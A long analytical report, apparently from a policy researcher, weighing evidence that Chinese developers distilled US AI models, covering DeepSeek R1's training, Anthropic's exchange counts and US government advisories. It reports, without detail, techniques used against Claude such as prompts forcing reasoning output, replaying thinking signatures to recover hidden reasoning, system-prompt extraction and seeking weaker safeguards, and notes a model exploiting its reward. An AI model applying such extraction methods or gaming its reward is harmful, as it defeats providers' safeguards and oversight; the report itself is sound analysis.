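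A student can learn to exploit a reward model. DeepSeek found that the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. A follower doesn't need a teacher's judgement for mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers.

### The released model as a research assistant

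The follower's staff can use a released model through an ordinary subscription to write training code, find bugs, summarise papers and plan experiments. Their volume of use isn't suspicious, and the leader would find it hard to tell them from engineers anywhere else.

This help speeds up the follower's research in general, so it involves no separate copying time. Suppose the follower would need ten months alone, the leader releases in month 1, and the assistant makes the remaining nine months of work 20% faster. That work then takes seven and a half months, and the follower finishes in month 8.5. The release has saved the follower a month and a half, even though it copied nothing. An analyst who counted only imitation would wrongly treat month 8.5 as the follower's independent date.

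A real follower would probably save less than this, partly because an assistant can speed up the engineers but not a training run that takes three months on the available chips. Without the leader's model, the follower could also still use its own models or open-weight ones, so the release helps only as much as the leader's model is better than the next best assistant. That advantage could still be large if the leader's models start to do research tasks that others can't.

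### Copying a technique

A follower can also learn how the leader built a model, or just that an approach works. OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, after training it by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the reasoning and published few details of the method. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with open weights, visible reasoning and a long account of the training.

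According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, and the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December, solved 79.2%. The measured lag in mathematics was therefore about a month. The September preview is a fairer starting date for learning from o1, and it gives a lag of four months. R1 was further behind in other areas, scoring 30 on a test of obscure facts where o1 scored 47.

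R1-Zero is the strongest evidence that DeepSeek could have done this without o1's reasoning. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. It gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and rewarded correct answers in the required format, without providing any examples of reasoning. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times as common as it began to recheck its work. DeepSeek's own researchers had published the training algorithm, GRPO, in 2024.

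V3-Base may still have absorbed some of the leader's reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its training text, taken from the web, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add them deliberately. A follower can get this kind of help without opening an account with the leader, and the leader can hardly prevent it. But DeepSeek puts V3-Base's knowledge cutoff at July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released, so the training text is unlikely to have included o1's outputs.

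DeepSeek also ran the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released in August 2024, before any reasoning model. After the training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. All this is DeepSeek's own account, but the Qwen experiment at least doesn't depend on what was in DeepSeek's training data.

DeepSeek might not have built R1 by January if OpenAI had never released o1. A rival's success shows that a line of research is worth more time and chips, even when the rival explains nothing. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of possible continuations, but neither approach succeeded. A company that knows the goal is reachable has more reason to keep going after failures like these. How much time that knowledge saved DeepSeek is unknown.

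A follower that copies a technique can start as soon as the idea becomes known, even before a release. It also doesn't need good access to the product. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because, it said, the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

### Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

R1's training also illustrates why collected answers can take a follower only so far. For each question, GRPO has the model write a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and scores every one. An answer's *advantage* is

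advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

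Reinforcement learning adjusts what a model already tends to do, so the student has to generate its own attempts. Another model's answer may contain steps that the student would almost never take, and training the student to reproduce them is imitation. As Interconnects points out, generating attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts can't replace the student's own.

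Teacher data can help the student succeed occasionally, which gives it successes to learn from in reinforcement learning. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance is about 81%. Reinforcement learning can then produce most of the remaining improvement without the teacher.

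On this view, losing access to American models would not hurt the leading Chinese developers very much. The teacher's examples give them a cheap start, but the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning that they run themselves. They could also get that start by sampling their own models many times and training on the few successes, or by paying experts to write out solutions, as American developers do on a large scale. Both are slower or more expensive than querying a rival's model, but a large company could do either. Reinforcement learning also tends to involve harder problems, such as building enough varied tasks and marking them in a way the student can't cheat.

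R1's development partly supports this. To make R1-Zero's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand starting examples, cleaned up from R1-Zero's solutions. After this fine-tuning, the AIME score was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. A first round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and later training raised it to 79.8%. On a test of how well a model handles users' requests, the final R1 scored 92.3 and R1-Zero scored 53.6. The extra stages made the model much more usable but barely better at mathematics. But because the starting examples came from DeepSeek's own model, the comparison can't show how much a stronger teacher's examples would have added.

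In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, by contrast, training on the teacher's examples beat reinforcement learning alone by 25 points on AIME. Size probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek reports that its first attempts at reinforcement learning, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and that the large gains appeared only with bigger models. A follower with a strong base model can use reinforcement learning to gain abilities that a weaker model has to learn from a teacher's examples.

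It's less clear what happens with skills that are new even to a strong follower. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the base model could already do, while distillation can add new patterns of reasoning. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that when a model can't produce even a partly correct solution, it first needs an expert's solution, expanded into steps it can learn from. The expert can be a person, so this doesn't show that a follower needs a rival's model. But it does mean that teacher data should save the most time where the follower's own attempts nearly always fail and human examples are expensive.

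### What the follower still has to supply

A follower with perfect access to the leader's answers would still need a base model and chips for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many as the 800,000 examples contained.

Distillation can save the computing power that goes into producing training data. Interconnects, which describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, reports that the makers of Olmo 3 used millions of GPU hours for this. When a follower buys answers through an API, the leader's chips generate them. That is especially useful to Chinese developers, who have more money than they can spend on chips because export controls limit the supply.

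Skill is harder to buy. Someone has to choose the examples, build tasks that can be marked reliably, notice when the model is exploiting the reward, and keep a large training run stable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on 512 chips, the R1-Zero run took 198 hours and the R1 run about 80, which is under twelve days altogether. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, the two runs and their data cost $294,000, excluding V3-Base and earlier experiments. The final runs took less than a tenth of the four months between o1-preview and R1. If DeepSeek began the work only after seeing o1-preview, it spent most of that time on research and preparation, and an equally well-equipped company with less experience would have taken longer.

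## Judging the evidence that followers trained on leaders' outputs

An accusation of distillation usually makes three claims: the follower collected a leader's outputs, it trained a model on them, and the training made the model more capable. The earlier claims can be true even if the later ones are false. A company may collect a rival's outputs only to compare the rival's product with its own. Training on the outputs may not help either, because some teacher models' outputs make a student model worse. Distillation shortens the copying time only if all three claims are true.

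Different people hold the evidence for each of three claims: that a follower collected a leader's outputs, that it trained on them, and that this made its model more capable. A leader can see who queries its models, so its logs can show that collection took place. Training happens on the follower's computers, so outsiders have to rely on what the follower publishes, on leaks, or on traces in the finished model. A gain in capability is the hardest to establish, because someone would have to train the same model with and without the leader's outputs and compare the two.

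### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Later that year, the US House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, quoted that finding in testimony to the committee. Outsiders can't check any of these statements, because OpenAI has not published the records behind its accusation.

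OpenAI went further in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. The Taipei Times reports that, according to an internal review, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically, and networks of unauthorised resellers offered other ways around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek was using the outputs to train the next generation of R1.

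All of this except the last claim is about collecting outputs. The memo is public, as FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes, but the internal review is not, so readers have only OpenAI's word for how it tied the accounts to DeepSeek and what DeepSeek did with the outputs. The memo deals largely with the year after R1's release. If DeepSeek's staff were collecting outputs in late 2025, that makes the original accusation more believable, but it doesn't show that they did so before January 2025.

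DeepSeek has answered mainly through its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. In the paper, DeepSeek says that OpenAI's answers got into the base model's web text by accident, but that the worked solutions in R1's later training came from its own models. In its replies to the referees, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. Peer review tested this account to some extent, because the referees could ask awkward questions and *Nature* published the answers. But referees don't audit a company's servers, so readers still have to take DeepSeek's word for where the training data came from.

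The two companies' accounts conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek's staff could have collected OpenAI's outputs even if R1's mathematical reasoning came from reinforcement learning, as the R1-Zero experiment suggests. OpenAI's outputs could also have influenced R1 through DeepSeek-V3, which helped prepare R1's training material and could have passed on anything it had learned from OpenAI's models. For R1, deliberate collection is plausible but unproven. DeepSeek admits to accidental training on OpenAI's text, and neither company has shown how much difference that text made.

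### Anthropic's exchange counts

Anthropic has published much more detail, starting with the figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers.

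Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The public can't inspect this evidence either, but the claims are specific enough that the accused companies could rebut them in detail if the claims were false.

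In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for five companies, over periods of two weeks to three months. The daily averages in the table are each count divided by the number of days in its period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *February disclosure* | | | |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | – |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | – |
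| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | – |
| *September disclosure* | | | |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |

DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. If DeepSeek had kept up that pace from May to July, it would have reached almost 80 million. But it may equally have had only one busy fortnight. The increase from 150,000 to 12.1 million is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic gave no period for the February count.

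Growth in these counts may also partly reflect better detection. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the September count came after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. This rate is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily traffic within weeks, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba some earlier traffic that it had missed.

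Not all exchanges become training examples, either. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Z.ai over ten days in June and says Z.ai used most of them to clean up outputs it had already distilled. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't know, or hasn't disclosed, what share. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used certain coding tools. These are serious accusations in themselves, but serving customers with a rival's model improves the follower's own model only if the follower trains on the answers.

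DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure are about a fifth as many as the examples it used to fine-tune its small distilled models. They could still have been useful as tests or as examples of unusually hard tasks. But the small count makes it hard to argue that Claude contributed much to DeepSeek's models before February 2026, unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic.

A count of the requests a developer sends could miss many of the outputs it obtained. Uren describes a grey market in which resellers, known as transfer stations, pass requests from China to American models. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers keep logs of their customers' conversations and sell them to model developers. A developer that buys these logs gets the outputs without sending the requests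 itself, so a count of its own traffic won't include them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of this kind.

Shared resellers can also cause traffic to be attributed to the wrong developer. Anthropic found that some accounts in the pools Alibaba used had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. The total that Chinese developers collected is therefore more certain than each company's share of it.

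### What happened to the answers

The design of the requests is good evidence of why the companies sent them. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then saved the results and converted them into fine-tuning data. Another company tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Very few ordinary customers would go to this trouble to get the reasoning in a standard format.

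Anthropic also states that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows, but it may have learned this because the companies' engineers also used Claude as a programming assistant. SenseTime used Claude to write the distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which exposed its code and results to Anthropic. Alibaba and Z.ai also used Claude in their research on training. If Anthropic's knowledge comes from such sessions, it is nearly as good as evidence from inside the company.

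Anthropic words some other claims more weakly, saying that Z.ai "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training. It also infers that MiniMax set up a reseller to harvest exchanges, because the service hides its owner and sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. In the February case, Anthropic had caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, before the new model came out, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public plans. That is good circumstantial evidence that the outputs were meant for that model.

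Chinese researchers' own publications provide evidence of training that doesn't depend on an American company's word. For a November 2026 investigation that appeared in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Several of the papers describe the whole process:

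- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses and trained smaller Qwen models on them.
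- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model.

These papers report training on leaders' outputs, which settles the question for the models they describe. They also show that the practice was respectable enough to publish. But the datasets were small and the students were mostly small models or university experiments, so the papers don't show that Alibaba trained its best models the same way. They also reveal little about government policy. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation for industry but contain no instruction to distil American models.

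In its investigation, Reuters also cited a person familiar with the discussions who said Chinese AI developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. This suggests that some of them were collecting outputs for training, since companies that weren't would have little reason to ask.

### The US government's statements and Kimi K3

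The US government first adopted the companies' accusation as policy on 23 April 2026. In a memorandum to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said they used jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and proxy accounts to avoid detection. The State Department then ordered its diplomats to warn other countries about models distilled from American ones, according to a cable that Reuters saw and GMA News reported. Repeating the accusation through diplomats doesn't add evidence for it.

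In July, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios made a much more specific claim. He wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had used distillation from Claude Fable to develop the model, but he did not say what the information was. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the post, and CyberScoop adds that he accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation.

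Moonshot announced K3 just 37 days after Claude Fable 5 came out. Uren reports that US export controls made Fable unavailable for part of that time, and that Anthropic announced their removal on 30 June. In five weeks, a developer could collect a model's answers and run a late round of fine-tuning, but it could not do the main training of a model as large as K3, which takes perhaps three months. If Kratsios's accusation is right, Moonshot used Fable's answers only in the late stages of training K3, and most of K3's capability must have come from somewhere else, possibly including older Claude models.

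Anthropic's September disclosure doesn't confirm the claim that Moonshot used Fable for K3. Anthropic says that Moonshot's traffic went mostly to its Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. It describes an attempt on Fable by Z.ai, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards. The government may have other sources, or Anthropic may have left something out. There is good evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs on a large scale, but the claim about Fable depends on unpublished information.

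On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the fullest official account, a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. The agencies also claim that Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that they accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3.

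According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say DeepSeek has run a campaign since late 2024 that fed the training of R1 and V3. They list its targets as Claude 3.7, several versions of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, several GPT-4 variants, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of these models existed. GPT-5, for example, came out seven months later. The agencies may have meant later updates that DeepSeek released under the same names, or they may have put all of DeepSeek's targets in one list. Either way, only the GPT-4 variants on that list could have contributed to the original R1.

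The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. SecureWorld points out that the agencies give no cost estimate of their own and no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is an inference and a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

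The advisory is only partly independent of what Anthropic had published. The agencies cite industry disclosures about reseller networks with tens of thousands of accounts, and their description of MiniMax switching targets within a day closely matches one in Anthropic's February post. But they also name StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused, and their claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok must come from other companies or from intelligence. Google had published its own report on distillation on the day of OpenAI's memo, and Uren counts Google among the three companies that accused Chinese developers of coordinated harvesting that month. Several companies with separate logs have therefore reported the same kind of collection, which is better evidence than several officials repeating one company's findings.

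### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

Anyone can look for indirect signs without access to a company's logs. The most popular sign is a model that gives the wrong name when asked what it is. Shortly after R1's release, the security firm Wallarm tricked DeepSeek's system into revealing its hidden instructions. According to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, Wallarm's researchers were rightly cautious about the result, which they thought "seemed to indicate that it may have received transferred knowledge from OpenAI models".

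The innocent explanation is that the web contains a lot of text written by AI. People have posted chatbot conversations on forums, published articles that ChatGPT wrote, and uploaded collections of its answers. A developer that trains on a large sample of recent web pages will take in many statements such as "I am ChatGPT, a model trained by OpenAI", and its model may repeat them. DeepSeek gives this explanation for the OpenAI text in V3-Base's training data.

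A model that calls itself by another model's name is stronger evidence of deliberate distillation if models trained without it rarely make that mistake. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on ChatGPT's answers on purpose. If 60% of models trained that way would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so would 40% of models trained on ordinary web text, then seeing the developer's model do so raises the chance only to 60%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A model that gives its own name correctly is even weaker evidence against distillation, since a careful distiller would replace "Claude" with its own product's name before training.

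If Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic reported in September, a user who asked "Kimi" for its name and heard "Claude" may have been talking to Claude. A tester can rule this out by downloading the open weights and running the model on their own machine. The same precaution makes sense for capability tests, because a score obtained through the follower's own service might partly reflect the leader's model. There is no evidence that this has affected a published lag, but DeepSeek reportedly picked out users of coding tools, which testers often use too.

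Testers can also measure how closely two models resemble each other, for example by comparing the words and phrases they tend to use or how often they make the same unusual mistake. FDD mentions that after DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers claimed the company had switched to training on outputs from Google's Gemini. The best-known argument was that the two models tended to use similar expressions.

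Training on another model's outputs leaves marks of this kind. For example, the open model that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT conversations came to answer in lists, as ChatGPT does. But those conversations came from public websites and chat channels, where other people had shared them. A resemblance can therefore be good evidence that a model learned from another model's text, but it doesn't show who collected the text or whether the developer knew that a model had written it.

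A resemblance is more informative if the tester also compares the follower with other models of the same age, because their training data will include much of the same web text. It also helps to know when the training text ends. V3-Base's ends in July 2024, so web pages can't explain a resemblance between it and a model released in 2025. A resemblance in hidden reasoning is more suspicious than one in ordinary answers, because most users can't see hidden reasoning and so can't post it online. Even then, the follower might have bought the text from a reseller or got it from a third developer's model that had learned from the leader's.

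### Denials and interests

In April the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Beijing also asked the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and accused it of wanting a monopoly.

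Chinese officials responded differently in private. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Their reported reply disputes whether the conduct is wrong but gives little indication of whether it happened.

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported Anthropic's February accusations, and none of the six companies in the September advisory answered The Next Web. Silence isn't an admission, especially when a company faces possible sanctions and its statements could be used against it. DeepSeek's statements about R1 are the only detailed reply from any of them, and they don't address the 2026 campaigns. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society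 Policy Institute described the accusations to The Korea Times as "still contested allegations".

The accusers have a lot to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their best models, while many Chinese competitors give theirs away. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips, and rapid Chinese progress suggests that the controls don't work. Anthropic argues in the February disclosure that this progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for controls. If readers accept this, a short lag no longer counts against the policy.

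The government has its own interest in the accusations. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the distinction between stolen and legitimate open models could let the administration act against Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that American businesses use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the day after the accusation against Moonshot that sanctions would be "on the table". An analysis from Fudan University describes the campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models. Fudan is a Chinese university commenting on an official Chinese grievance, so it isn't neutral either.

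The accusers' interests are a good reason to distrust their loaded language and their claims about what distillation explains, but a weaker reason to doubt that the accused companies collected outputs. Anthropic has named companies, dates, numbers of accounts and methods. One of the companies, Alibaba, is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so inventing a case against it would presumably be legally risky. The disclosures also include facts that embarrass Anthropic, such as thousands of fraudulent accounts getting past its restrictions.

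### The missing comparison

There is much less evidence that the outputs improved the followers' models. Just Security states that China's efficiency gains clearly didn't rest on engineering alone, and cites the February disclosures of large-scale extraction as support. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model gained from them. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News that his company couldn't precisely quantify the improvement, although he called it "meaningful" and "substantial". He did say with confidence that the companies had "distilled us at scale".

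As evidence of a gain, Anthropic says that distillation in its own research brought significant improvements in coding, reasoning and agentic work, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. This fits DeepSeek's experiments, in which small models improved greatly after training on R1's solutions. But Anthropic hasn't published the size of the improvements or what the student models could already do, and a weak student has much more to learn from Claude than Qwen or Kimi does after months of its own reinforcement learning.

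Leaders may also have lowered the quality of the outputs. According to SecureWorld, the September advisory recommends that American developers secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, for instance with shallower reasoning. A follower that trained on millions of such answers would gain less than the number of exchanges suggests and might even lose capability. Exchange counts will become a worse measure of the benefit to followers as leaders use this defence more.

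People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement. A Chinese developer could provide one by training a model without the American outputs and publishing its scores, but it would have to admit that it had those outputs.

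## Testing whether followers respond to releases and restrictions

Without a direct comparison of models trained with and without American outputs, the best available evidence comes from events that changed which outputs followers could collect. American developers have released better models, withheld others and made copying harder. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has told its researchers to stop copying. A follower that depends on American outputs should react to these events differently from one that doesn't.

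| Event | A tied follower | An independent follower |
|---|---|---|
| The leader releases a better model | Soon starts collecting from it | Has little reason to collect from it |
| The leader withholds a capability | Matches it later than usual | Matches it when it would have anyway |
| The leader blocks copying | Has a longer lag | Has the same lag |
| The follower stops copying | Falls behind rivals that continue | Keeps pace with them |

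Some analysts also treat a steady lag as evidence of dependence. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have consistently been a few months behind since early 2025, and that a repeating cycle of distillation is the better explanation. The newsletter AI Under Heaven similarly reports that Chinese equivalents arrive four to six months after each American advance. But an independent follower that improves as fast as the leader also stays a constant distance behind. The gap has also varied. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts it at roughly 3 ECI points in January 2025 and 9 points that November, and warns that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

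### Collecting from a new model

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, so it could see how the company responded when a new Claude model came out. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In Posner's terms, MiniMax took less than a day to notice the leader's product and act on it.

It's much harder to tell how badly MiniMax needed the new model's outputs. Switching to a new model can be as simple as changing its name in each request, so a developer that expected to save two weeks would switch as readily as one that expected to save a year. The switch shows that MiniMax changed what it collected in response to the release, but not that its own model would have come out later if Anthropic had waited.

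Other campaigns followed Claude's release dates less closely. Alibaba's, the largest that Anthropic has measured, targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 between May and July 2026, even though Opus 4.8 was available by June, when Z.ai was collecting from it. Alibaba may have stayed with the older models because its extraction method worked on them. Xiaomi's timing seems to have depended on its own product. It offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, saved its customers' conversations, and replayed them through Claude. Most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending.

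### Matching a capability that Anthropic withheld

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of withholding. Anthropic restricted access to the model when it launched on 7 April 2026, because it feared that people would misuse the model's hacking skills. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or the later Mythos 5, neither of which the general public can use. One would expect this from either kind of follower, because neither could easily query the models.

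Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, but with restrictions on hacking. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that when Fable detects a request related to cybersecurity or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. For these requests, a follower's accessible frontier was therefore below the public frontier even after Fable's release.

Z.ai tried to get around the restriction on Fable while preparing its GLM-5.3 model. According to Anthropic, its researchers used public records of software flaws to create capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They tried to collect Fable's solutions but eventually gave up, then collected solutions from another American company's leading model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees chose these models expressly because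 they thought the safeguards were weaker. The restriction therefore changed which models Z.ai collected from but did not stop it from collecting.

The next question is how long followers took to match Mythos Preview. As early as June, security researchers said that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios (*Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity*, 2026). But finding a bug is only part of an attack, and in AISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

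GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was the first model to nearly match Mythos Preview at building working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the results of Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the attempts were independent, so the test can't show which model is better.

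A follower matched the withheld model, Mythos Preview, on ExploitBench in August, roughly four to five months after its launch and five to six months after Anthropic's staff first had it. AISI puts the usual lag in hacking at four to seven months between releases, so the follower took about as long as followers usually take to match released models.

GLM-5.3 did less well in other tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag would place GLM-5.3 level with American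 models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

Even a quick match wouldn't show that followers are independent. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, and AISI says it made the same leap in hacking as Mythos Preview, so followers had to wait at most three or four weeks for a comparable teacher. If a tied follower could use GPT-5.5 as soon as it came out, withholding Mythos Preview would have delayed that follower by no more than those few weeks, which is too little to detect when estimates of its lag differ by months.

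Some evidence suggests that Z.ai did take this route. In their September advisory, the US agencies accuse it of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Anthropic says Z.ai extracted hacking skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 also took full control of a program in 4% of the tasks, while GLM-5.2 had always failed. But a computer can mark capture-the-flag challenges, so Z.ai could also have used its challenges for reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the improvement came from each method.

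### The October 2026 safeguards

In autumn 2026 Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much harder to collect. When a program calls Claude, the reply contains a thinking signature, which is a reference to the model's raw reasoning, instead of the full text. The program can send the signature back with a later request so that Claude can look up its earlier reasoning. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved these signatures, started new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning.

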